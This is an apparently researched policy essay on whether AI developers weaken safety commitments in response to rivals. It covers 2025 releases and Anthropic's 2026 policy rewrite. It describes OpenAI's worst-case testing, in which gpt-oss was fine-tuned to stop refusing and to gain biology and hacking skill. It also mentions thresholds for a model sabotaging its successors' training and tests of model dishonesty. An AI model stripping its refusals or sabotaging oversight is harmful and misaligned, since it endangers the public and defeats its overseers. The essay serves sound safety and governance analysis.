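A fixed baseline date limits total risk only if each developer also counts other developers' models. If the risks are independent and every company measures only its own model against 2023, each finds that it adds 0.1 points, far below the cap, and all fifteen pass. The table gives the total risk added after fifteen attempted releases.

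| How the models relate | Step rule: each adds at most 0.1 points to the current world | Each model alone adds at most 0.5 points to the world of 2023 | All models together add at most 0.5 points to the world of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous, and attackers switch freely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each more dangerous than the last, and attackers switch freely | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent risks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

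For deliberate misuse, the second row may be a fair approximation, and a company could keep total risk within the cap by comparing its own model with 2023, without knowing anything about its rivals. For accidents and loss of control, the third row is closer, so somebody would have to add up the risk from every developer's models, which no company can do well with the information it has.

Ziosi and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in April 2026, asking how developers can measure risk so that results are comparable between companies and reveal a build-up across the industry. Limits in other industries do not always solve this problem either. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Even if every plant met the limit, twenty plants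 would add more risk than two. But plants are easy to count, and a national regulator can see all of them.

Measuring from a fixed date is possible but laborious. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of an attack scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, then estimates the same scenario with them and takes the difference. The method needs adjusting for loss of control, because a world without advanced AI has no such risk to serve as a baseline, so the added risk is the total. For other dangers, the comparison becomes harder to test over time. A trial of how much a model helps novices needs a comparison group without AI, but ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers.

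People disagree most about baselines for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. That directs effort to the releases that add the most risk, but a model could receive lighter scrutiny than an equally capable one released a year earlier, because closed models have improved since then. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts comparisons with other models as one source of evidence but not as the only test. It is strictest about open weights because nobody can recall them once they are released. Under a fixed cap on total risk, an open-weight release would permanently use up part of the allowance.

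Alaga and Chen leave the choice of baseline open, but recommend that developers say which one they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow. In the example, companies that had followed the rules would have to add safeguards to models that had each passed the test when they were released.

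### How French trams avoid levelling down

GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", is the European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. French decrees apply it to both urban and mainline railways, according to *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems* (Boucault, 2018). At first sight it resembles a competitor clause, because it judges a new system against systems that others already run.

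*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the French safety authority for urban rail and ropeways, describes a principle with a near-identical name but quite different details. A builder that wants to justify a new system by comparison must choose a reference system with a good operating record, and the state's inspectors must accept the choice. The builder must also account for improvements in good practice and lessons from operation. It may not offset a higher risk of derailments or collisions by reducing the number of pedestrians hit by trams. The aim is to prevent safety from getting worse, and because good practice improves, the required level tends to rise.

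The guide also rules out an argument very similar to the one in Birch's memo. A new tram line may draw people out of their cars, and a builder might want to count the road accidents this prevents in the tram's favor. STRMTG does not allow this, because it would inevitably lower the safety of future tram and metro systems. The builder may be right that passengers would otherwise travel more dangerously, just as Birch may be right that attackers would otherwise use Alder's model, but the French rule still requires the tram itself to be as safe as a good existing one.

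Under a similar rule for AI, Birch could not use Alder's model as its reference unless Alder had a good safety record and a regulator approved the comparison, so the margin rule would fail. France has already extended the principle to one use of AI, automated road transport for passengers (STRMTG, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent*, 2025).

But GAMAB does not limit total risk. Twenty equally safe tram lines will have more accidents than one, and fifteen AI models with independent risks could each match an approved reference while total risk kept growing. The principle also depends on operating experience. Trams have enough accidents for an authority to tell a good safety record from a bad one, whereas a few years without an AI-assisted biological attack reveal little about a model's safety. For new designs with no suitable reference, the 2022 guide requires an explicit analysis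 showing that the system meets a safety target set beforehand. The most capable AI models seem closer to these new designs than to systems with a suitable reference.

### Would developers obey a fixed cap?

The main objection to a fixed cap is that it may stop only the developers who respect it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies may be unable to keep to a historical standard unless the whole industry or an international body adopts one. Suppose three of the five developers in the earlier example obey the cap and two ignore it. All five release one model in the first round, which uses up the cap's 0.5 points. The three that obey the cap then stop, while the other two release two more models each.

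If the risks are independent, the total added risk reaches 0.9 points instead of 1.5, so the careful companies have prevented 40% of the increase even though the cap has failed. But if attackers can switch freely between models, and the other two companies would have built equally dangerous ones whatever the careful three did, then the careful companies have prevented nothing and have lost customers to their rivals. The value of obeying a cap alone therefore depends on the same facts about substitution as the argument for a competitor clause. Substitution is a much better argument against stopping alone over bioweapons than over loss of control.

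A cap could also add to the pressure to hurry. If five releases use up the allowance, Alder, Birch and Cedar each have a reason to finish testing early so they are among the five. A company that expects to be sixth has a reason to conclude that its model adds less than 0.1 points, and the estimates are uncertain enough that it could. Giving each developer its own share would reduce the rush, but they would have to agree on the shares and decide what to leave for newcomers.

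The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. Better information would help prevent the kind of error that led Alder and Birch to lower each other's standards. If "baseline" means the weakest company's standard, the proposal is the margin rule with a margin of zero. If it means the typical company's standard, one company that lowered its own would have less influence, but the baseline could still fall as more companies did the same. A fixed minimum would limit the damage in either case. If Birch had been required to block at least 85% of dangerous requests, its rival's second slip in the earlier example would have changed nothing.

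Somebody would still have to set that minimum or add up the total, and a company with a finished model is poorly placed to do either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breaches a threshold. We can infer little from this about whether the developer of the sixth model would agree to wait while five equally dangerous ones stayed on sale.

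## What developers did when models reached their thresholds in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that might have reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Both companies strengthened their safeguards, although neither had shown that its model had reached the threshold. OpenAI then compared another of its models with rivals' models before publishing its weights. Several companies released models without the safety reports they had promised. No developer publicly cited a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

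### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards of its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, for any model that had passed the threshold or that the company could not yet show to be far enough below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, and that it had begun preparing for ASL-3 after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged to be below the threshold.

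Until then, Anthropic had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and had defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. It now added classifiers, separate programs that read questions and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be noticed.

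Anthropic acted because it lacked proof that the model was safe, without requiring proof that it was dangerous. The burden of proof was the opposite at NASA on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. Rivals' models had no obvious part in Anthropic's decision. Anthropic said the filter should stop help that goes beyond what people can do without large language models, so a competitor's chatbot offering the same help would not make the filter unnecessary.

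But the decision was provisional, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. In a discussion reproduced with *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter accepted that Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment, but asked whether the provisional label meant that it had technically not broken the original. If a developer adds safeguards but never decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, its promises can be hard to check.

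### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that it was the first model the company treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, gave the agent ten hard questions that required thorough literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Seven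 outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent gain looked minor by itself, but several together could put a model over it. OpenAI guarded against this gradual increase in risk across its own models by adding up the gains.

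The decision came two months after Anthropic's, so OpenAI may have been following a competitor in adopting stricter safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned Anthropic's precautions alongside a warning that OpenAI published on 18 June. In that warning, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said that it expected its next models to reach High and that early versions of its new safeguards were already running on o3, although o3 was below the threshold.

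OpenAI was moving in this direction before Anthropic acted. In February it judged that versions of its deep research product without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a finding that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes. OpenAI would also have had difficulty building the monitoring, recruiting biologists to attack it and training human reviewers in the month between Anthropic's release and the June warning. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic when it gave its reasons.

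Anthropic may still have influenced when OpenAI acted, or its choice to act without proof, which both companies described in similar words. Restricting biology answers is easier when a main competitor has just done the same. The argument in Birch's memo would also have favored stronger safeguards here, because with a filter on Claude Opus 4, an unprotected ChatGPT agent would have become the more attractive model for an attacker. But OpenAI did not make this argument, and its own test results are enough to explain what it did.

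OpenAI kept the stricter treatment at least into its next release, also treating its main reasoning model as High in the *GPT-5 System Card*. Outsiders could test the new filters, but not the security. A review titled *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to have the security controls its framework requires at High. The reviewer also considered the standard too vague for outsiders to disprove such a claim.

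### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. This was the 2025 decision that relied most openly on comparisons with rivals. OpenAI could not withdraw the models or repair their safeguards after release, so it needed to know how dangerous they could become if someone deliberately removed those safeguards.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers using the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed the attackers were a skilled group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous questions until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For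 biology, they taught it to search the web more effectively and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that o3 had inserted. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They reported the following biology results.

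| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
| Long answers about the stages of making a weapon | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three | Lower |
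| Average of four SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1; the other two not tested | About level |

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The retrained model scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

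### How much the comparison with rivals mattered

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, so the model did not need the safeguards that High requires. OpenAI used the comparison with rivals to judge whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, not to excuse a missing safeguard. It concluded that the release would not do so.

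Still, Wallace and colleagues write that they gave the difference from existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company could do so little after publication. They say their findings, including this comparison, contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI did not say what it would have done if gpt-oss had been below High but far ahead of every other open model.

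The set of rival models used for comparison also changed during the assessment. At first OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them and found that they were good enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished its work a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger step.

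In this case, though, the smaller estimate of added risk may well have been right, because an attacker could have used the Chinese models instead. OpenAI's method probably also underestimated those models, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain them to be dangerous or give them the same tools as OpenAI's model, and an attacker could do both.

Other weaknesses make the added risk harder to judge. Most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results are uncertain by several percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run or retrain. That ease could matter a great deal to an attacker with modest resources, because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the gain in biology came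 from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Others had already published "uncensored" versions of several open models, so an attacker might get much of that gain without OpenAI's expertise.

The margin below the threshold was also narrow. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3. In July OpenAI had described its previous models as on the cusp of High and had warned that small steps could add up. Less than three weeks later it released gpt-oss, a model near that level that it could never recall. Putting stricter safeguards on ChatGPT agent and then publishing gpt-oss was consistent with OpenAI's framework, because the company had judged, on uncertain evidence in both cases, that the two models fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

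Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers only compare each new open model with earlier ones, a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any single large step. They urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. The next developer can now compare its model with gpt-oss, but that would complete a ratchet only if the developer then lowered a requirement because of it. In August 2025, OpenAI cited rivals' models as a reason to publish its own, but it did not cite a broken promise by any rival or waive a safeguard that its framework required.

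### Missing reports

The clearest evidence of falling standards in 2025 concerns documentation. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and called it its most capable model, but published no model card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, and made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul summit in 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson said a card was coming.

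Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the launch and was six pages long. Google denied that it had broken its commitments, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). It was still calling the model a preview and said it would publish a fuller report with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. A less serious possibility, he said, was that Google had adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model was available to everyone. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) fits the second explanation better, since it promises one detailed report for each family of models, after general release. But a preview can reach many people before then, and Google was already offering this one widely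 to American students.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". The company's newer reasoning models beat it on many tests, but OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety assessment. OpenAI was judging GPT-4.1 against its own best models, so a model that would have needed a report a year earlier could now go without one because the company had built something better. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. Some results appeared later, when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported a poor score on one test of resistance to manipulation and a good score on another.

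Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one in August. The Future of Life Institute, which compares developers' safety practices, dates xAI's risk management framework to 20 August. OpenAI had also published its report on its deep research tool weeks late, and critics found that Meta's report on Llama 4 had too little detail.

None of the companies said it had learned from another that a missing report has few consequences, though the sequence could be read that way. Google cited its own release stages, and OpenAI cited its own stronger models. Outsiders were the ones who raised competition. Bankston called Google's card part of a "race to the bottom", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be first was lowering standards across the industry.

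The silence is only weak evidence against a ratchet, since a company would gain little by announcing that it had skipped a report because Google had. But the lapses also have a plausible common cause in the drop in political pressure on all the companies. They had made their 2023 promises to the Biden administration. By April 2025 the Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that policies for growth should come before safety. The companies' reporting could have weakened at the same time for this reason, even if none had been watching the others.

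Google's later practice is evidence against lasting decline. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card for Gemini 3 Pro as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the model came out, so this card, at least, was not three weeks late. The date doesn't show whether the card was more informative than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

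*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. That is a respectable number, but the other articles all repeat the same report, so they do not confirm it independently. Faster methods might explain some of the reduction. By August, OpenAI was describing its routine tests of dangerous abilities as "scalable", and an automated test can finish in a fraction of the time that human experts need. But the sources also said that testing had become less thorough, which automation would not explain.

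City AM attributes the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. That competition was not a ratchet, because OpenAI did not cite a rival's shorter tests to justify its own. A few months later, OpenAI still tested gpt-oss extensively when it thought the release called for it.

### Comparisons across companies

Rivals were slow to copy Anthropic's safety framework, which suggests that competition was not raising standards. Meta published its own 17 months after Anthropic did. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but only twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute found no framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

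DeepSeek and Alibaba, which made R1 and Qwen 3, had no published thresholds to cross and no promised safeguards to omit, which complicates the comparison for gpt-oss. A developer without a safety policy can lower the measured risk of other developers' releases without breaking a promise. Such a case counts as a rival's crossing, the first sign of a ratchet, only if the second developer applies its own threshold to the rival's model. OpenAI did not claim that any of the three comparison models had reached High.

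The existing frameworks differ greatly in strictness. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and eleven cover the security of model weights, but METR's comparison records only whether a policy includes an element, so a weak version counts as much as a strong one. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI, for example, aims to have its model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This target measures how often the model refuses, so a very capable model could meet it as easily as a harmless one. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below one half on a public test. The Institute found that neither figure was tied to a particular safeguard.

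Both comparisons describe companies at one point in time, so it is hard to tell from them whether standards rose or fell during the year. More frameworks existed at the end of 2025 than at the start. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, but the developers still decide what it contains. The Midas Project tracks changes to these policies, and its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies are both writing the standards and grading themselves against them.

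Competition may also have improved safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for making models behave as intended. This is plausible where customers notice the result, since few people want an assistant that ignores instructions. The argument is weaker for biology filters and safety reports, because ordinary customers gain little from either and may find the filters annoying.

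### The cases against the four signs

| Case in 2025 | Signs of a ratchet | Best other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | Reporting fell short of a promise, but Google cited no rival and later published a card on time | Haste, or a rule that full reports can wait until after a preview |
| GPT-4.1, April | OpenAI omitted a report but cited no rival | Its own newer models meant that it no longer counted GPT-4.1 as "frontier" |
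| Shorter testing at OpenAI, April | Testing reportedly fell, but OpenAI cited no rival | Haste, with some possible savings from automation |
| Claude Opus 4, May | None; safeguards rose | Anthropic's rule for models it cannot show to be below the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, July | None; safeguards rose and OpenAI kept the stricter treatment for GPT-5 | OpenAI's own test results since February |
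| Grok 4, July | The model card was late, but xAI cited no rival | Haste at a company whose framework dates from the following month |
| gpt-oss, August | OpenAI cited rivals' models as a reason to release, but waived no required safeguard | The model tested below OpenAI's own threshold |

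## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and what other firms did next

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models it could not make acceptably safe. It kept its existing safeguards, including the filters added for Claude Opus 4, but now promised the stronger ones planned for more capable models only if it had a clear lead or its rivals were equally careful. Anthropic justified the change partly by what it expected competitors to do. No developer had publicly given such a reason for lowering a requirement in 2025.

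### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has two lists instead. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second covers what Anthropic thinks all leading developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally.

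| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more harm than COVID-19 | Extend the current protections to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
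| Sabotage sensitive work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research new kinds of security, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour and publish the results | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

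The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends widens as models become more capable. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, the recommendation requires a result, but Anthropic promises only to carry out projects, and it could finish all of them and still be unable to argue that its model was safe.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund identify two ways the rewrite weakened future requirements. Level 4 security, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from such a model to an acceptable level.

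That second change removed the threshold two weeks after Anthropic announced, on 10 February, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below it but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The timing deserves scrutiny, though there is some evidence that Anthropic did not remove the threshold at the last minute to avoid its requirements. Work on the new policy had begun a year earlier, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the threshold did not require one.

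Anthropic replaced its old promises with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's released models and some it uses only internally. The roadmap's value depends on how demanding its goals are. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. By April, Anthropic had launched them, counted the goal as achieved and replaced it with more detailed ones.

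### When a decision depends on marginal risk

The new policy still allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain in its Risk Report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and how the comparison influenced its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and obtain regulation.

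Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Under the 2024 competitor clause, the board only had to consult the trust.

If Birch had adopted these rules, it would have had to tell the public that models like its own posed a high risk, set out what it knew about Alder's safeguards, and persuade an outside body as well as its directors, rather than rely on a memo to its board. But Anthropic seems to decide for itself whether marginal risk played a major role. It also has to make the extra disclosures only if it first concludes that the industry's risk is high, which may rarely happen. For biological weapons, Anthropic reports that it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk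 is low, but that its tests do not show the risk is high.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Appendix A of the policy contains three conditional commitments. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

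If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has that argument. But this duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If Birch followed this rule and needed nine months to complete its safety argument, it would at first have to wait. If it learned after three months that Cedar was about to catch up, it could proceed with six months of work unfinished, unless it had strong evidence that Cedar's model would be well protected.

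This resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a leader can act safely when it is far ahead but takes more risk as the gap closes, so a promise of this kind helps most when competition is weakest.

The next commitment applies when competitors are close but careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have, or will soon have, highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying its own models until it can. One careless or secretive competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. For example, if one competitor publishes convincing evidence and another publishes nothing, Anthropic cannot have strong evidence about both.

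The last commitment does not require a highly capable model, and a single careful rival can trigger it. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard if it could do so for no more effort or money than the competitor spent, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This could spread a cheap improvement in filters, for example, but is less likely to spread safeguards that take a long time to build.

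Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors were careless, but for future models it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing.

| What Anthropic knows | Under the 2024 competitor clause | Under Appendix A, for a highly capable model |
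|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Keep the required safeguards | Make a strong safety argument or wait |
| Every close rival is well protected | Keep the required safeguards | Match them or wait |
| A close rival is poorly protected | May lower the requirement | No duty to wait |
| A close rival's safeguards are unknown | Keep the required safeguards | No duty to wait |

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under the 2024 clause, that uncertainty favoured the stronger safeguards, because Anthropic needed a reason to lower them. Under Appendix A, it is a reason not to wait. A rival that wants Anthropic to slow down therefore has to provide evidence of its own safety, because Anthropic is free to continue if the rival says nothing.

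### Revisions up to July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In April it added that it could still pause in situations Appendix A does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Two thresholds also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, redefines the ability to make novel weapons. A model must now be able to replace the scarce specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, whereas before it only had to help such a team significantly. That sounds harder to reach, but the definition now includes weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, where the earlier text referred to harm far beyond it. Anthropic's example of a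 baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Against that baseline, a competitor's new release would not make Anthropic's own model look less dangerous.

The threshold for automated research has become more precise. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is probably due to automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. "Highly capable" now has the same definition, so the clarification could also postpone when the duties to delay begin.

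Anthropic did not attribute any of these revisions to a competitor. In February, it had warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Version 3.4 repeats that acknowledgment.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives the most detailed defence of it. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old promise was already affecting how Anthropic judged its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that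 models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic's conclusions were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is a serious objection to any strict threshold. The developer runs the tests, and the more a positive result would hurt it, the stronger its motive to avoid one. But there are other ways to deal with that motive, such as having an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Removing the consequence makes it easier for the developer to report the danger honestly, but it also removes the main reason the developer would have acted differently after an honest report.

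Karnofsky's second argument is that Anthropic could not have met the higher requirements in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attacks by then, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without something close to a pause. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that level 5, the highest on RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky argues that with such distant goals, staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive.

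Karnofsky contrasts this with the protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy put pressure on its staff to build filters that were hard to get around, and he believes the company would not otherwise have reached the same standard. He thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable. But he worries that the policy also led Anthropic to work hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and that this took effort away from basic security.

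But the filters are also evidence for the old policy. When Anthropic built them, it had both a public goal and a promise not to release the model without them. Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to the goal, because people across the company knew that leadership supported it and would be embarrassed to miss it. That may be right, but a single success when both were present can't show how much the threat of delay contributed. The Roadmap will be a better test of his explanation because it keeps the goal without that threat.

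Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. More than nine months after strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky says a company that can show neither safety nor danger is in a "grey zone". He expects that if Anthropic paused there, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in future, but does not want to promise one before knowing the circumstances.

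Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic executive, made the same argument to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic and Karnofsky describe the underlying problem somewhat differently. The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which developers would all be safer if they all held back but none wants to do so alone. Karnofsky, who stresses that his views are his own, does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, conditional promises will do little to restrain those companies. He therefore expects little from Appendix A, which he regards as a signal of Anthropic's intentions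 with small benefits and drawbacks.

### Had Anthropic ever promised to pause?

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, partly because its own accounts conflict. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. But since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if other developers did not take similar measures. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments in that situation. This overstates the 2023 policy, whose only such exception was for extreme emergencies.

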